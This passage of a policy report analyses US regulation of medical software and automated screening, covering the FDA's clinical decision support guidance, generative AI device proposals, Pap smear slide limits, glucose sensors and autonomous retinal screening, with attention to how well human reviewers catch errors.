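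Doctors are also least likely to notice errors in long-term predictions. Suppose a program predicts that each of a doctor's 100 patients has a 10% risk of a heart attack over ten years. If heart attacks are spread evenly over the decade, about one patient will have one each year. If the program is badly wrong and the true risk is 15%, there will be about three heart attacks every two years. No doctor could detect that difference from experience. Reviewing the basis for each prediction would not reveal it either, because the inputs and reasoning could look sensible. Finding the error takes a study of many patients, which the exemption lets the company avoid submitting.

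### Whether the 2022 guidance went too far

Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for health, had a serious legal argument. Congress did not mention urgency, risk scores or lists of options in the recommendation criterion. According to the law firm Covington, the FDA seemed to put significant weight on the plural "recommendations" in the statute, and many people thought this went beyond what Congress intended. An agency can narrow an exemption it dislikes by adding conditions, which subjects companies to rules that no legislature passed.

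There was also a practical problem when a patient's condition had one standard treatment. A company that wanted to avoid regulation had to add options to the software's answer that no good doctor would choose, which made the software worse without improving the doctor's review. The critics seem right about this, and enforcement discretion is a reasonable fix.

Their argument about urgency is weaker. The review criterion requires that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation, which someone with only seconds to act cannot do. By moving urgency from the recommendation criterion to the review criterion, the FDA gave its policy a stronger legal basis and continued to regulate nearly the same products. The National Law Review found at least one leftover reference to time-critical decisions under the recommendation criterion.

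Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. The citation is thin, but the concern is sound, because experiments with doctors have since found the effect repeatedly. These experiments also suggest that the FDA may have been wrong to draw the line at urgent decisions, because automation bias affects unhurried ones too.

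Gonzalez and Newberger call the 2022 disclosure requirements "virtually impossible to meet". Companies had to explain enough for a doctor to check the output without giving away proprietary methods, and some models are too complex for anyone to explain this way. Under the 2026 guidance, companies can summarize the general approach, and they should put the information most relevant to the decision first and avoid overloading the user.

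Shorter explanations may do little harm. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not significantly reduce the damage from a biased model. A doctor is also more likely to read one paragraph than ten pages. Losing the validation results would matter more, because they show how often the software is wrong and for which patients. The FDA still recommends that companies describe these results, but a company can now more easily defend a brief description.

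### What is known about the pressure for change

Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced that the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Anyone may comment on guidance after it appears, but the FDA did not ask for public comment beforehand, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for such substantial changes. They advise companies, which benefit from the new text, yet they ask whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. They write that software offering risk scores or likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has validated it properly.

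Industry pressure is partly documented. Companies and their lawyers objected to the rule on single outputs, the treatment of risk scores and the disclosure list, and the FDA then loosened all three. This sequence suggests that pressure influenced the FDA, but it doesn't show that a particular company obtained particular wording. The FDA may instead have been persuaded by a good legal argument.

The changes were also smaller than industry might have hoped, and Covington concluded that they were not a fundamental deregulatory shift. The FDA kept image-reading software under regulation and did not restore the leniency towards some consumer tools proposed in its drafts. Although it presented the revision as a policy on AI, it did not mention AI-specific rules in the text. It also gave no clear answer on doctors' chatbots or on AI-written prescription renewals, which Utah has tested under its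 own arrangements.

### Health records and radiology

A doctor's review also depends on what other agencies require companies to disclose. A rule that the health department's technology office finalised in 2023 requires developers of certified electronic health records to give users access to information about how predictive tools were developed and tested. People often call these summaries model cards. In December 2025 the office proposed HTI-5, a deregulatory rule that would remove the model card requirement and many others, and took comments until late February 2026. The FDA's own disclosure recommendations for exempt software are not binding, so without model cards a doctor could lose the only information about a built-in tool that its developer had to supply.

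Radiology software cannot use the Cures Act exemption, but in 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of image-reading software, petitioned the FDA for a separate exemption for some types of radiology AI. Under its proposal, a company with clearance for one product of a given type could sell later products of that type without a new submission.

There is a reasonable case for this, because reviewing the tenth similar product from an experienced company may use FDA time that would do more good elsewhere. But clearance of an earlier product is weak evidence about a new model trained on different data. Most of these products assist a radiologist who still reads the scan, so the radiologist would become the main safeguard against a bad new version. The mammography experiments suggest that radiologists are poor at catching cancers that the software misses.

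### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and can give different answers to the same question. The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and the FDA left open whether it has the legal authority to act on the ideas in it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. It adds that the FDA did not address which generative AI tools are devices, so the Cures Act criteria still determine which products any new framework would cover.

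The FDA proposes to judge risk along two axes. One is how independently the software acts: it may only give information, direct the user towards an action, take actions under a professional's supervision, or act fully autonomously. The other is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The evidence a company must provide could then depend on where its product falls.

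Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes how the FDA's examples differ in risk. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash carries little risk, while advice on adjusting an insulin dose carries a lot, even though both are only information. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

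In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. Sending every patient to the emergency department would not make a product safe either, because the FDA would count needless referrals as a harm.

Unlike the exemption, this framework accounts for the consequences of a wrong output. Its weakness is that it ranks software supervised by a professional as less risky than the same software acting alone, when the difference should depend on how many errors the professional catches. If a reviewer has ten seconds per case and catches 2% of the errors, the product is effectively autonomous. The FDA could address this by asking companies to measure the error rate of the software and its supervisor together.

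### Testing software like a doctor

The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to generative AI. Because the software accepts an almost unlimited range of questions, the FDA suggests assessing it in much the same way as doctors. Medical schools and licensing boards set exams, supervise early practice and reassess doctors later, rather than testing them on every situation that might arise.

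A company would first run its finished product through large standardised tests without patients. The FDA lists ten abilities to examine, including recognising an emergency, expressing uncertainty, asking the right follow-up questions and calculating doses. A product that can carry out tasks by itself would also have to stop for human approval before irreversible actions. The FDA would test the product as users receive it, which matters because companies often build on a general model from another developer.

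The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, using one or more of five methods:

- running the product on past patients' data
- shadow deployment, in which the product works on live cases but clinicians don't see its output
- conversations with actors who play patients
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases
- a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial

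Shadow deployment is safe and fairly cheap, and it shows how often the software errs. Because doctors never see the output, it cannot show whether they would catch the errors. A company could therefore collect good evidence about its software and none about the doctors' review that is supposed to make it safe. A prospective study in which doctors use the product can measure both, but the FDA does not expect to require one in every case.

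The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. The Chamber, a business federation, wants tests of the specific tasks that a product is sold to perform. The objection is fair, because a person who passes a hard medical exam can almost certainly also do many easier things that the exam leaves out, whereas software that passes may fail at some of them. Goodman and Morgan's worry about recognising hard cases is an example of this problem. The FDA's list would meet part of the objection, since it covers much more than medical knowledge.

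### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The paper's most consequential idea is that the FDA might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks if the company monitors it more closely after sale. The company might repeat the standard tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, or watch for signs that performance is drifting. The agency also asks whether software could do some of the supervising, and so take over part of the work of the human on the loop.

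Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring AI devices to market, had asked for this trade at an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024. It openly argued on grounds of money as well as safety: "Premarket evidence can bankrupt companies before they get to market." A study before sale also examines one frozen version of the product, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This is an advantage when the developer of the underlying model can change it without involving the device maker.

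A firm with a commercial interest made a documented request, and an FDA paper later raised the same idea, but this does not prove that the request influenced the paper. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA had accepted a version of the trade in earlier guidance on other devices, though in her experience officials have been reluctant to use it.

Checking a random sample of outputs can reveal a rise in common errors quickly but miss a rare, fatal error for years. If independent clinicians review 1,000 random outputs a month and recognise every error, an update that raises the overall error rate from 1% to 3% will raise their monthly count from about 10 to about 30, and the company will soon notice. But if the product makes a fatal kind of error once in 10,000 outputs, the clinicians would need to review about 30,000 outputs, which takes 30 months, to have a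 95% chance of seeing even one. A product that gives 100,000 answers a month would make about 300 such errors in that time.

A study of 1,000 cases before sale would also have had about a 90% chance of missing that error. Monitoring is no worse than such a study at finding rare errors, but patients are exposed to the errors until it finds them, unless complaints or accident reports reveal the fault sooner.

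The trade also depends on the FDA being able to require monitoring after sale. Lenz thinks that the changes before sale appear to fit within the FDA's existing processes, but that the monitoring ideas may require new legal authority. The agency could therefore find it easier to relax requirements before sale than to enforce monitoring afterward. When the FDA earlier asked how to track the performance of AI devices in use, industry groups opposed universal monitoring requirements, MedTech Dive reported. Patients asked for stronger reporting, and medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it.

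The American Hospital Association suggested that detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance, according to 24x7 Magazine. Hospitals would get new tools sooner and more cheaply. They might also have to do some of the monitoring, since they have the outputs and the patients, and the poorest hospitals would find that hardest.

### How companies and doctors responded

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes as a way to think about risk, but doesn't want them to become a new classification system that automatically triggers heavier requirements. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the actual risk. The history of the Cures Act exemption supports that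 warning, since Sepsis Watch's developers took care to stay within the exemption's limits.

The Chamber also asks the FDA to decide whether a product is exempt under the Cures Act before applying the new framework. This would preserve the full exemption for software that advises doctors, including its reliance on review that nobody measures. The Chamber wants the risk rating to reflect whether there is a human reviewer and how qualified that person is. Qualifications are easy to record, but in the experiments even very experienced radiologists often followed bad suggestions. Time per case and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be better measures.

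Doctors' organisations have focused on who is responsible for mistakes. The AMA, the main American doctors' association, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. Provider organisations went further and lobbied the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

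Doctors have an obvious interest in this position, especially as nearly all of them also want to keep the final say over AI recommendations. The two demands are more compatible than they look. A doctor can judge whether a recommendation suits a particular patient and can reasonably be held responsible for that judgment, but only the developer can realistically measure how often the software is wrong across thousands of patients. The Cures Act exemption gives developers little reason to measure this, because it lets them rely on the doctor's review instead.

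## Cervical smear screening and the daily limit on slides

Unlike the Cures Act exemption, US rules on cervical screening protect the reviewer's time by limiting how many slides one person may examine in a day. Regulators have had to decide how this limit applies now that machines do part of the searching.

In a Pap smear, a clinician collects cells from the cervix and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a specialist trained to recognise abnormal cells, searches the slide for cancer and for changes that could lead to it. Abnormal slides go to a pathologist. Slides that the technologist calls normal are usually not looked at again, although laboratories must re-examine 10% of them.

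### How press reports led to the limit

In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that laboratories were missing many cervical cancers. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) quotes a headline about "cut-rate Pap mills" whose screeners had an "incentive to rush". Some laboratories paid technologists by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. IRE, an association of investigative journalists, wrote in its summary of the investigation that about one in four cases of cancer went undetected.

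Several women had died of cervical cancer after high-volume laboratories with state contracts wrongly reported their smears as normal. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993) recounts that the main professional bodies opposed the law. They pointed out that none of the offending laboratories had professional accreditation, and cytologists wanted the government to make accreditation compulsory instead.

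*42 USC 263a*, reproduced on OpenJurist, requires the health secretary to set a maximum number of slides that one person may screen in 24 hours. Laboratories must record the number of slides each person screens and the hours spent screening. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and fines can reach $10,000 per violation or per day.

Congress left the daily limit to regulators, who set it at 100 slides, examined over no less than eight hours. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine up to 50, and slides examined for a second employer count toward the limit. The laboratory must also set a personal limit for each technologist, based on performance, and reassess it every six months.

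The daily limit of 100 slides came from expert consensus, according to the FDA presentation *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016). Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired a professional committee on the subject, told Paxton that the numbers had no scientific backing. A limit on slides cannot prevent every missed cancer, because some samples do not contain the abnormal cells.

### Why a countable limit is unusual

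An inspector can check a slide limit with simple arithmetic on the laboratory's records. Inspectors can also check a minimum crew rule by counting, but only the slide limit controls how much work each person has. Someone who reads 100 slides in eight hours has an average of 4.8 minutes for each.

The limit also changes competition between laboratories. Any laboratory that receives 1,000 slides a day needs at least ten technologists to examine them by hand. Without a limit, a careful laboratory could lose business to one that charged less because its staff rushed.

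The rule still can't ensure that screeners pay attention, and abnormal slides are uncommon enough for vigilance to decline. It also depends on someone calculating each person's limit. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory catch its own staff exceeding the limit. Laboratories checked that nobody had passed 100 slides but often forgot to lower the limit for people who worked shorter hours. When an inspector finds a breach, the laboratory has to rescreen every slide that the person examined that day, which gives it a financial reason to comply.

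### How a slide came to count as half

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, made by Hologic, which scans each slide and selects the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. A technologist looks at these areas, called fields of view, and reports the slide as normal if they look normal and the sample is adequate. If anything looks abnormal, the technologist examines the whole slide.

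A technologist therefore still decides every case, but looks at the fields the machine selects. If those fields don't include the abnormal cells, the technologist may call the slide normal without having seen them.

Looking at a few fields takes less time, so the FDA set a limit of 200 slides a day for Hologic's system. It set 170 for a competing system from Becton Dickinson, approved in 2008. To measure workload in their approval studies, the companies recorded only each technologist's hours and slides per day. According to Gutierrez, they did not record the time spent on each slide.

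The labels also left unclear how to count a slide that a technologist examined both ways. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which enforces CLIA, counted differently from some professional inspectors, and in 2009 it asked the FDA to settle the matter. In a notice of July 2010, the FDA gave one method for both systems:

| Type of review | Counts as | Average time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
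| Selected fields only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 minutes |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| Selected fields, then whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

The total may not exceed 100. A technologist can therefore reach 200 slides only if none of them needs a full review. If a share *f* of the imaged slides needs one, the maximum is 100 / (0.5 + *f*). The maximum is 153 if 15% of slides need a full review and 100 if 50% do, at which point the machine no longer raises the limit.

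The half-slide count reinterprets the 1988 limit. The number stayed at 100, but a "slide" came to require half as much human work. Regulators had workload data to support this, and the 2010 notice reversed part of the increase the labels had allowed. Some inspectors had read the Hologic label as allowing a technologist to examine 200 imaged slides in a day, 15% of them fully. The new method counts that work as 130 slides, which is above the limit.

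### Whether faster screening misses more disease

The notice standardised the counting but did not establish that 2.4 minutes is enough. A review of the evidence in CAP Today, a pathologists' magazine, concluded that faster screening cancels out the improvement in detection from imaging. Accuracy rose with time spent on the slides, and heavier workloads led to more missed disease. The review called the federal maximum "certainly too high for most cytotechnologists".

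A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology reached a similar view in 2011. Its recommendations appear in Elsheikh (2012), in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening*, and three other professional societies endorsed them:

- A laboratory's average should not exceed 70 slides per technologist per day, using the FDA's 2010 count.
- Nobody should screen smears for more than seven hours of an eight-hour shift, and breaks should be mandatory.
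- Technologists should fully review at least 15% of slides.

Seventy slides in seven hours allows six minutes per slide, or three if the technologist reviews only selected fields. If 15% of slides get a full review, a count of 70 corresponds to about 108 actual slides, compared with 153 at the legal maximum. But the 70 is an average across a laboratory, so some technologists could exceed it.

The federal committee that advises on CLIA discussed the slide limit in February 2012. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, Gill (2012) told the committee that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that changing the numbers alone would not be enough. Roberson (2012), speaking for cytotechnologists, asked for flexibility because the 100-slide limit predated automated screening. Birdsong (2012), speaking for several professional societies, wanted regulators to reassess the limits by their effect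 on detection.

Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later timed 102 technologists. Gutierrez reported that the median time for a full manual review was consistent with a limit of about 100 slides a day. The limit would have been lower if it were based on the time within which technologists finished three-quarters of slides. But these times don't show how fast technologists can work without missing disease. Gutierrez proposed that the imaging machine calculate a separate count for each technologist from recent performance, but the federal limit stayed at 100.

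### The legal maximum, the target and the working day

Federal rules forbid laboratories from using the maximum as a performance target. The FDA repeated this in its notice and complained that supervisors were not setting individual limits as the law requires. Bredt estimated that 95% to 99% of technologists had a personal limit equal to the legal maximum. It is unlikely that nearly all of them were equally fast and accurate, so many laboratories were probably treating the individual assessment as a formality.

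Moriarty doubted that most technologists reached a high personal limit, because even a full working day usually contained only six and a half or seven hours of screening. Seven hours allows 87 slides. Most studies found that imaging raised productivity by 30% to 50%, well short of the doubling that a ceiling of 200 would permit.

Moriarty had also heard rumours, when the first imaging system appeared, of owners telling technologists to finish 200 slides before going home, but she did not know of anyone who did this. The pressure from pay and quotas before 1988 is better documented. She credits the limit and other checks for the rise in quality since then, and she is probably right that ending quotas of 200 manual slides helped. But laboratories also began preparing samples better and testing for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, so nobody can say how much of the improvement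 came from the limit.

### Fully digital screening

In January 2024 the FDA authorised Hologic's Genius system, which replaces the microscope with a screen. It photographs the whole slide, and an AI algorithm picks out cells and clusters to show in a gallery of small images. The technologist must look through the whole gallery and can also move around the full image.

FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes a trial in which teams at four laboratories read 1,994 slides by hand, then with the older imager, then with the new system. An expert panel decided the correct answers. The results for high-grade lesions, the precancerous changes most likely to become cancer, were:

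| Method | Correctly rated high-grade or worse | Correctly rated below high-grade |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope alone | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| Older imager | 77.9% | 96.6% |
| Digital system with AI | 81.5% | 94.8% |

This is good evidence that software can help technologists, but the gain is smaller than it looks. Teams called 23 of 762 high-grade readings completely normal both with the digital system and by hand. The improvement came from grading abnormal slides more accurately, which affects how urgently a patient gets treatment, not from missing fewer high-grade lesions altogether. The teams also raised more false alarms with the digital system, reading normal slides as a definite lesion or something more serious 3.3% of the time, up from 1.8% by hand. They always used the two methods in the same order, at least two weeks apart, so familiarity with the slides may have helped the digital system.

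Each digital review counts as half a slide, so the maximum is again 200 a day, but it is much easier to reach. With the older imager, any abnormality required a full review, which raised the slide's count to 1.5. With Genius, a technologist returns to the glass slide only if the diagnosis is uncertain. A laboratory that used to examine 15% of its slides fully could go from 153 a day to nearly 200 under the same limit if its technologists were rarely uncertain.

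Hologic supports the higher workload with a timing study of the 12 technologists in the trial. Its instructions for users, *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), report median times from 46 to 148 seconds per case and almost no relation between speed and accuracy. The fastest technologist caught 92.3% of abnormal slides, while the slowest caught 98.0% but wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the normal ones.

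Eleven of the 12 technologists had median times below the 144 seconds that a 200-case day allows, which supports the limit. But the study compared technologists with each other. A skilled technologist may be both quick and accurate, and would still miss more if an employer made them go faster. Between 31% and 39% of the slides at each laboratory were abnormal, far more than in ordinary screening, and the technologists were not working full days on the study. It therefore provides little evidence about accuracy on the 180th slide of a shift in which nearly every slide is normal.

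Imaging systems appeal to laboratories commercially because they reduce the number of technologists needed. A laboratory with 1,000 slides a day needs at least ten technologists to read them by hand, seven with the older imager if 15% need full review, and five with the digital system if none go back to the microscope. Hologic says on its marketing page *Genius® Digital Diagnostics System* that the half-slide count "increases workload potential" and cites studies in which review took about half as long. Where laboratories cannot hire enough technologists, faster review could spare patients a long wait for results. Laboratories could also use some of the saved time to review slides more carefully, but the counting rule lets them use all of it for more slides.

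### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The recent federal dispute has been over where people review slides. During the COVID-19 pandemic, CMS let pathologists and technologists examine digital images away from the laboratory. In September 2025 it withdrew this permission for cytology unless the remote site has its own CLIA certificate. According to the American Society for Clinical Pathology's *CMS Memo Revokes Remote Review of Cytology Digital Images* (2025), CMS staff said they lacked authority to make the arrangement permanent because the 1988 statute requires screening on a certified laboratory's premises.

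ASCP disputes that reading and asked CMS in February 2026 to reconsider. The restriction took effect in March, and CAP Today's *In support of remote cytology workflows* (2026) reports that pathology directors warn it could harm access and efficiency. They have a reasonable case, since a technologist at home can use the same images under the same daily limit. The premises rule has held because Congress wrote it into the statute. The 100-slide limit is only in a regulation, and the half-slide count is in product labels and FDA guidance, so agencies can change both without Congress.

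CMS may now do so. A September letter from the Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) shows that CMS asked for comments on the CLIA regulations as a whole that year. CMS has not announced a new slide limit.

States can set stricter limits, and New York has long allowed only 80 Pap slides a day per technologist. A laboratory director can raise this to 96 for an experienced technologist with documented accuracy, but must notify the state. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* proposed raising the general limit to the federal 100 and deleting the procedure for exceptions. Laboratories would still have to assess each technologist every six months, but would no longer have to tell the state when they let someone examine more than 80 slides.

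## Human checks removed after trials: glucose sensors, eye screening and mammography

Regulators let cytotechnologists examine up to twice as many slides a day without good evidence that they would catch as much disease at that speed. The evidence is better for dropping three other human checks: the finger-prick that confirms a glucose sensor's reading, the specialist who reads photographs of the retina, and the second radiologist who reads a mammogram. If patients do as well without a check, dropping it spares them pain, saves money or frees scarce specialists for other work.

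### The finger-prick before an insulin dose

Many people with diabetes inject insulin to lower their blood glucose. Too much insulin can cause seizures, coma or death, and too little leaves glucose dangerously high. People traditionally chose a dose by pricking a finger and testing a drop of blood in a meter. A continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn on the body, estimates glucose every few minutes and shows whether it is rising or falling.

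Until December 2016, FDA labels instructed American users to confirm a glucose sensor's reading with a finger-prick before taking insulin. An adult user was therefore the human in the loop and, unlike a hospital reviewer, would also suffer the consequences of a wrong dose.

In a survey of 999 adult sensor users, only 26% said they always confirmed the reading before taking insulin, and 41% relied on the sensor alone more than half the time.

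### What the FDA knew in 2016

Dexcom, a sensor maker, asked the FDA to let users of its G5 model take insulin without confirming the sensor's reading. *Dexcom G5 Mobile Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (Mullally, 2016), the agency's presentation to an advisory panel in July, reviewed the evidence. The average error of Dexcom's sensors had fallen from 26% to 9% over five models, compared with 5% to 9% for finger-prick meters. At dangerously low glucose levels, the G5 was much less accurate in children than in adults. When true glucose was between 40 and 60 mg/dL, 89% of readings in adults were within 15 mg/dL of the true value, compared with 54% in children.

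Dexcom had not run a trial comparing people who confirmed their readings with people who didn't, and FDA staff were unsure whether a large one would be worthwhile. The company used computer simulations instead. In one, 50,000 virtual patients ate a single meal. Dosing from the sensor was riskier when glucose was rising fast, but the sensor's alarms removed most of the added risk, on the assumption that every timely alarm prevented low glucose. In a second, two-week simulation, sensor users spent less time with low glucose only if they had switched on optional alerts.

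Dexcom also tested how people would use the device. Researchers asked participants to imagine waking at night with symptoms of low glucose and showed them a sensor display. Some said they would ignore the symptoms and go back to sleep. Training reduced some of the risks that these tests revealed.

Runge and Brown report in *FDA Panel Votes YES to Using Dexcom's G5 CGM for Insulin Dosing* that the panel voted 8–2 that the proposed use was safe, 9–1 that it was effective and 8–2 that the benefits outweighed the risks. In December the FDA approved this use for everyone with diabetes aged two and over. Users still had to prick a finger twice a day to calibrate the sensor.

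Dexcom's commercial interest is well documented. The morning after the vote, its chief executive told investors that the company would start talks about coverage by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, without waiting for the FDA's final decision (Caffrey, 2016, *Dexcom "Committed" to Bringing CGM to Medicare Population*). Kennedy and Brown (2016), in *FDA Approves Dexcom G5 CGM for Insulin Dosing*, called that decision a key step towards coverage.

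Patients wanted the change too. Dozens of witnesses told the panel that a new label would match how people already used the sensor, according to AJMC's *FDA Approves Dosing for Dexcom G5 CGM*. Dexcom's interest in the change is therefore weak evidence that the FDA gave way to the company at patients' expense.

### What the REPLACE-BG trial tested

REPLACE-BG, the first randomised trial to compare the two practices, reported its results after the FDA had decided. It assigned 226 adults with type 1 diabetes, at 14 US clinics, to rely on a Dexcom sensor alone (149 people) or to confirm its readings with a finger-prick (77 people) for 26 weeks. The main measure was the share of time their glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

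That share was 63% in the sensor-only group and 65% in the group that confirmed readings, unchanged from before the trial in both groups. After adjustment the difference was zero, and a loss of more than about 2 percentage points was unlikely. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 7.5 points. One person, in the group that confirmed readings, had a severe episode of low glucose. Roy Beck, one of the researchers, said the results supported the FDA's decision, according to Healio's *CGM without confirmatory blood glucose monitoring safe, effective in type 1 diabetes* (2017).

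The trial is good evidence for people like its participants, who used insulin pumps and mostly had their diabetes under control. It excluded people who had significant trouble sensing low glucose or had recently had a severe episode. It included no children, although the FDA's label covered them and the sensor was least accurate in children with low glucose. A group of 149 people is also too small to reveal rare harms. Even with no severe episodes in that group, the true risk over six months could have been as high as 2%.

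The sensor-only group still pricked their fingers 2.8 times a day on average, compared with 5.4 times in the other group. They calibrated the sensor twice a day and had instructions to test in certain situations, such as when they felt symptoms of low glucose that the sensor did not show. REPLACE-BG therefore showed that these patients could safely give up about half of their finger-pricks, or roughly 950 a year, but it did not test giving up nearly all of them.

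Later sensors that need no calibration made that possible. *A review of flash glucose monitoring in type 2 diabetes* describes a trial in which users of one such sensor cut their finger-pricks from 3.9 a day to 0.2 after a year.

### The Abbott sensors that read too low

In November 2025 Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they could give falsely low glucose readings. By 7 January 2026 the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reported that about 3 million sensors were affected. About 60 of the injuries known by then, and none of the deaths, had happened in the United States. The injury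 reports do not prove that the sensor caused each injury, and they probably miss others.

The label allowed users to base treatment decisions on these sensors without a finger-prick. A falsely low reading can lead someone to eat sugar they don't need or skip insulin they do. A finger-prick before either decision would have revealed the error, so the old rule would probably have prevented much of this harm among people who followed it.

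The finger-prick rule would also have helped people who followed it only some of the time, if the faulty sensor kept reading low. Suppose a user makes five treatment decisions a day and confirms a random one in four. The chance of at least one finger-prick is 76% within a day and 94% within two days. A large gap between the finger-prick and sensor readings would give the user a reason to distrust the sensor. The same user would have only a 25% chance of catching an error that affected a single decision. A few finger-pricks can therefore provide much of the protection against lasting faults, so it makes sense to keep some even if confirming every dose is not worth the trouble.

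In its recall letter, Abbott advised patients to use a blood glucose meter when "sensor readings don't match your symptoms or expectations". This takes little effort, but it works only if users notice a mismatch. High glucose can build up without obvious symptoms, and some participants in Dexcom's tests were ready to trust the display over symptoms they were told they had. A scheduled finger-prick, such as one on the first day of each new sensor, would not depend on the user suspecting a problem.

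Sensors can also read too high, which is more immediately dangerous because it can lead people to take too much insulin. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* describes an earlier problem of this kind with some Libre 3 sensors. Abbott had reports of two injuries and no deaths.

These harms have to be weighed against large benefits. *Current Eligibility Requirements for CGM Coverage Are Harmful, Costly, and Unjustified* cites randomised trials in which sensor users had fewer episodes of low glucose, and those who had frequent severe episodes benefited particularly. But those benefits come from wearing a sensor, and people could in principle wear one and still confirm its readings with a finger-prick. The best argument for dropping the finger-prick is that more people will wear a sensor, and more insurers will pay for it, if it replaces the meter instead of adding to it.

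That argument is plausible, and the 2016 decision was probably right, especially since many users were already ignoring the rule. Nobody seems to have compared the injuries from faulty sensors with the injuries that wider use prevented.

### Eye screening without an eye specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Medical societies recommend a yearly eye examination, but specialists are scarce and many patients do not go. With IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, patients can be tested in an ordinary doctor's office. A trained operator photographs the retina, and the software determines whether the patient should see an eye specialist. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* explains that the patient gets the result on the spot, without a specialist or a remote reading service looking at the image.

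The FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route in April 2018. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any medical specialty. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports the supporting trial of 900 people with diabetes and no known retinal disease. Researchers compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which used more detailed images.

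Of the participants, 198 had more than mild disease. The software detected 87.2% of them, missing about 25, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without such disease. Both figures beat the targets set in advance, 85% and 82.5%, but the confidence interval for detection extended down to 81.8%, so the true rate could be slightly below the target. The software could not use the images from about 4% of patients.

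The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes, and the software checks only for retinal disease caused by diabetes, whereas a specialist examining the same eye might notice other problems. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* points out that the software screens people for referral and does not make the final diagnosis.

A specialist therefore still sees the patients whom the software refers and can correct its false alarms, but nobody checks the patients it clears. If it clears someone wrongly, it may repeat the mistake when that patient returns a year later, and its maker may never find out. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* identifies the loss of continual feedback as the drawback of removing the clinician. Having specialists read a random sample of the cleared images, as Price proposes for medical AI in general, would restore some of that feedback cheaply.

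The benefit to patients depends on how many would otherwise have seen a specialist. Suppose 100 of a clinic's patients have the disease, half of them would keep an appointment with an eye specialist, and the specialist never misses a case. The specialist finds 50. If all 100 take the test during an ordinary visit, the software finds about 87, but those patients still need to see a specialist for treatment. The software gets more patients to a specialist if more than about 57% of those 87 go.

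Autonomous eye screening is much easier to complete than a separate appointment. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* mentions a randomised trial in which it raised the completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100%. A positive result should also make people more willing to attend a follow-up eye appointment.

The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an innovative but exceptional arrangement. The company saves its customers the cost of a specialist, but it also bears some of the cost when the software misses a case. This avoids the moral crumple zone that Elish describes, because the doctor who owns the camera does not take the blame for an image they could not interpret. But it may give the company little reason to look for errors, since a patient who loses sight years later could struggle to prove that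 an earlier test missed the disease.

Unlike companies that sell exempt advisory software, IDx-DR's maker had to show the FDA how often its software was wrong. A patient may be safer with a well-tested autonomous device than with an untested program whose advice a busy doctor approves.

In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested a later autonomous eye-screening system, AEYE-DS, in three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes it.

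### One radiologist instead of two

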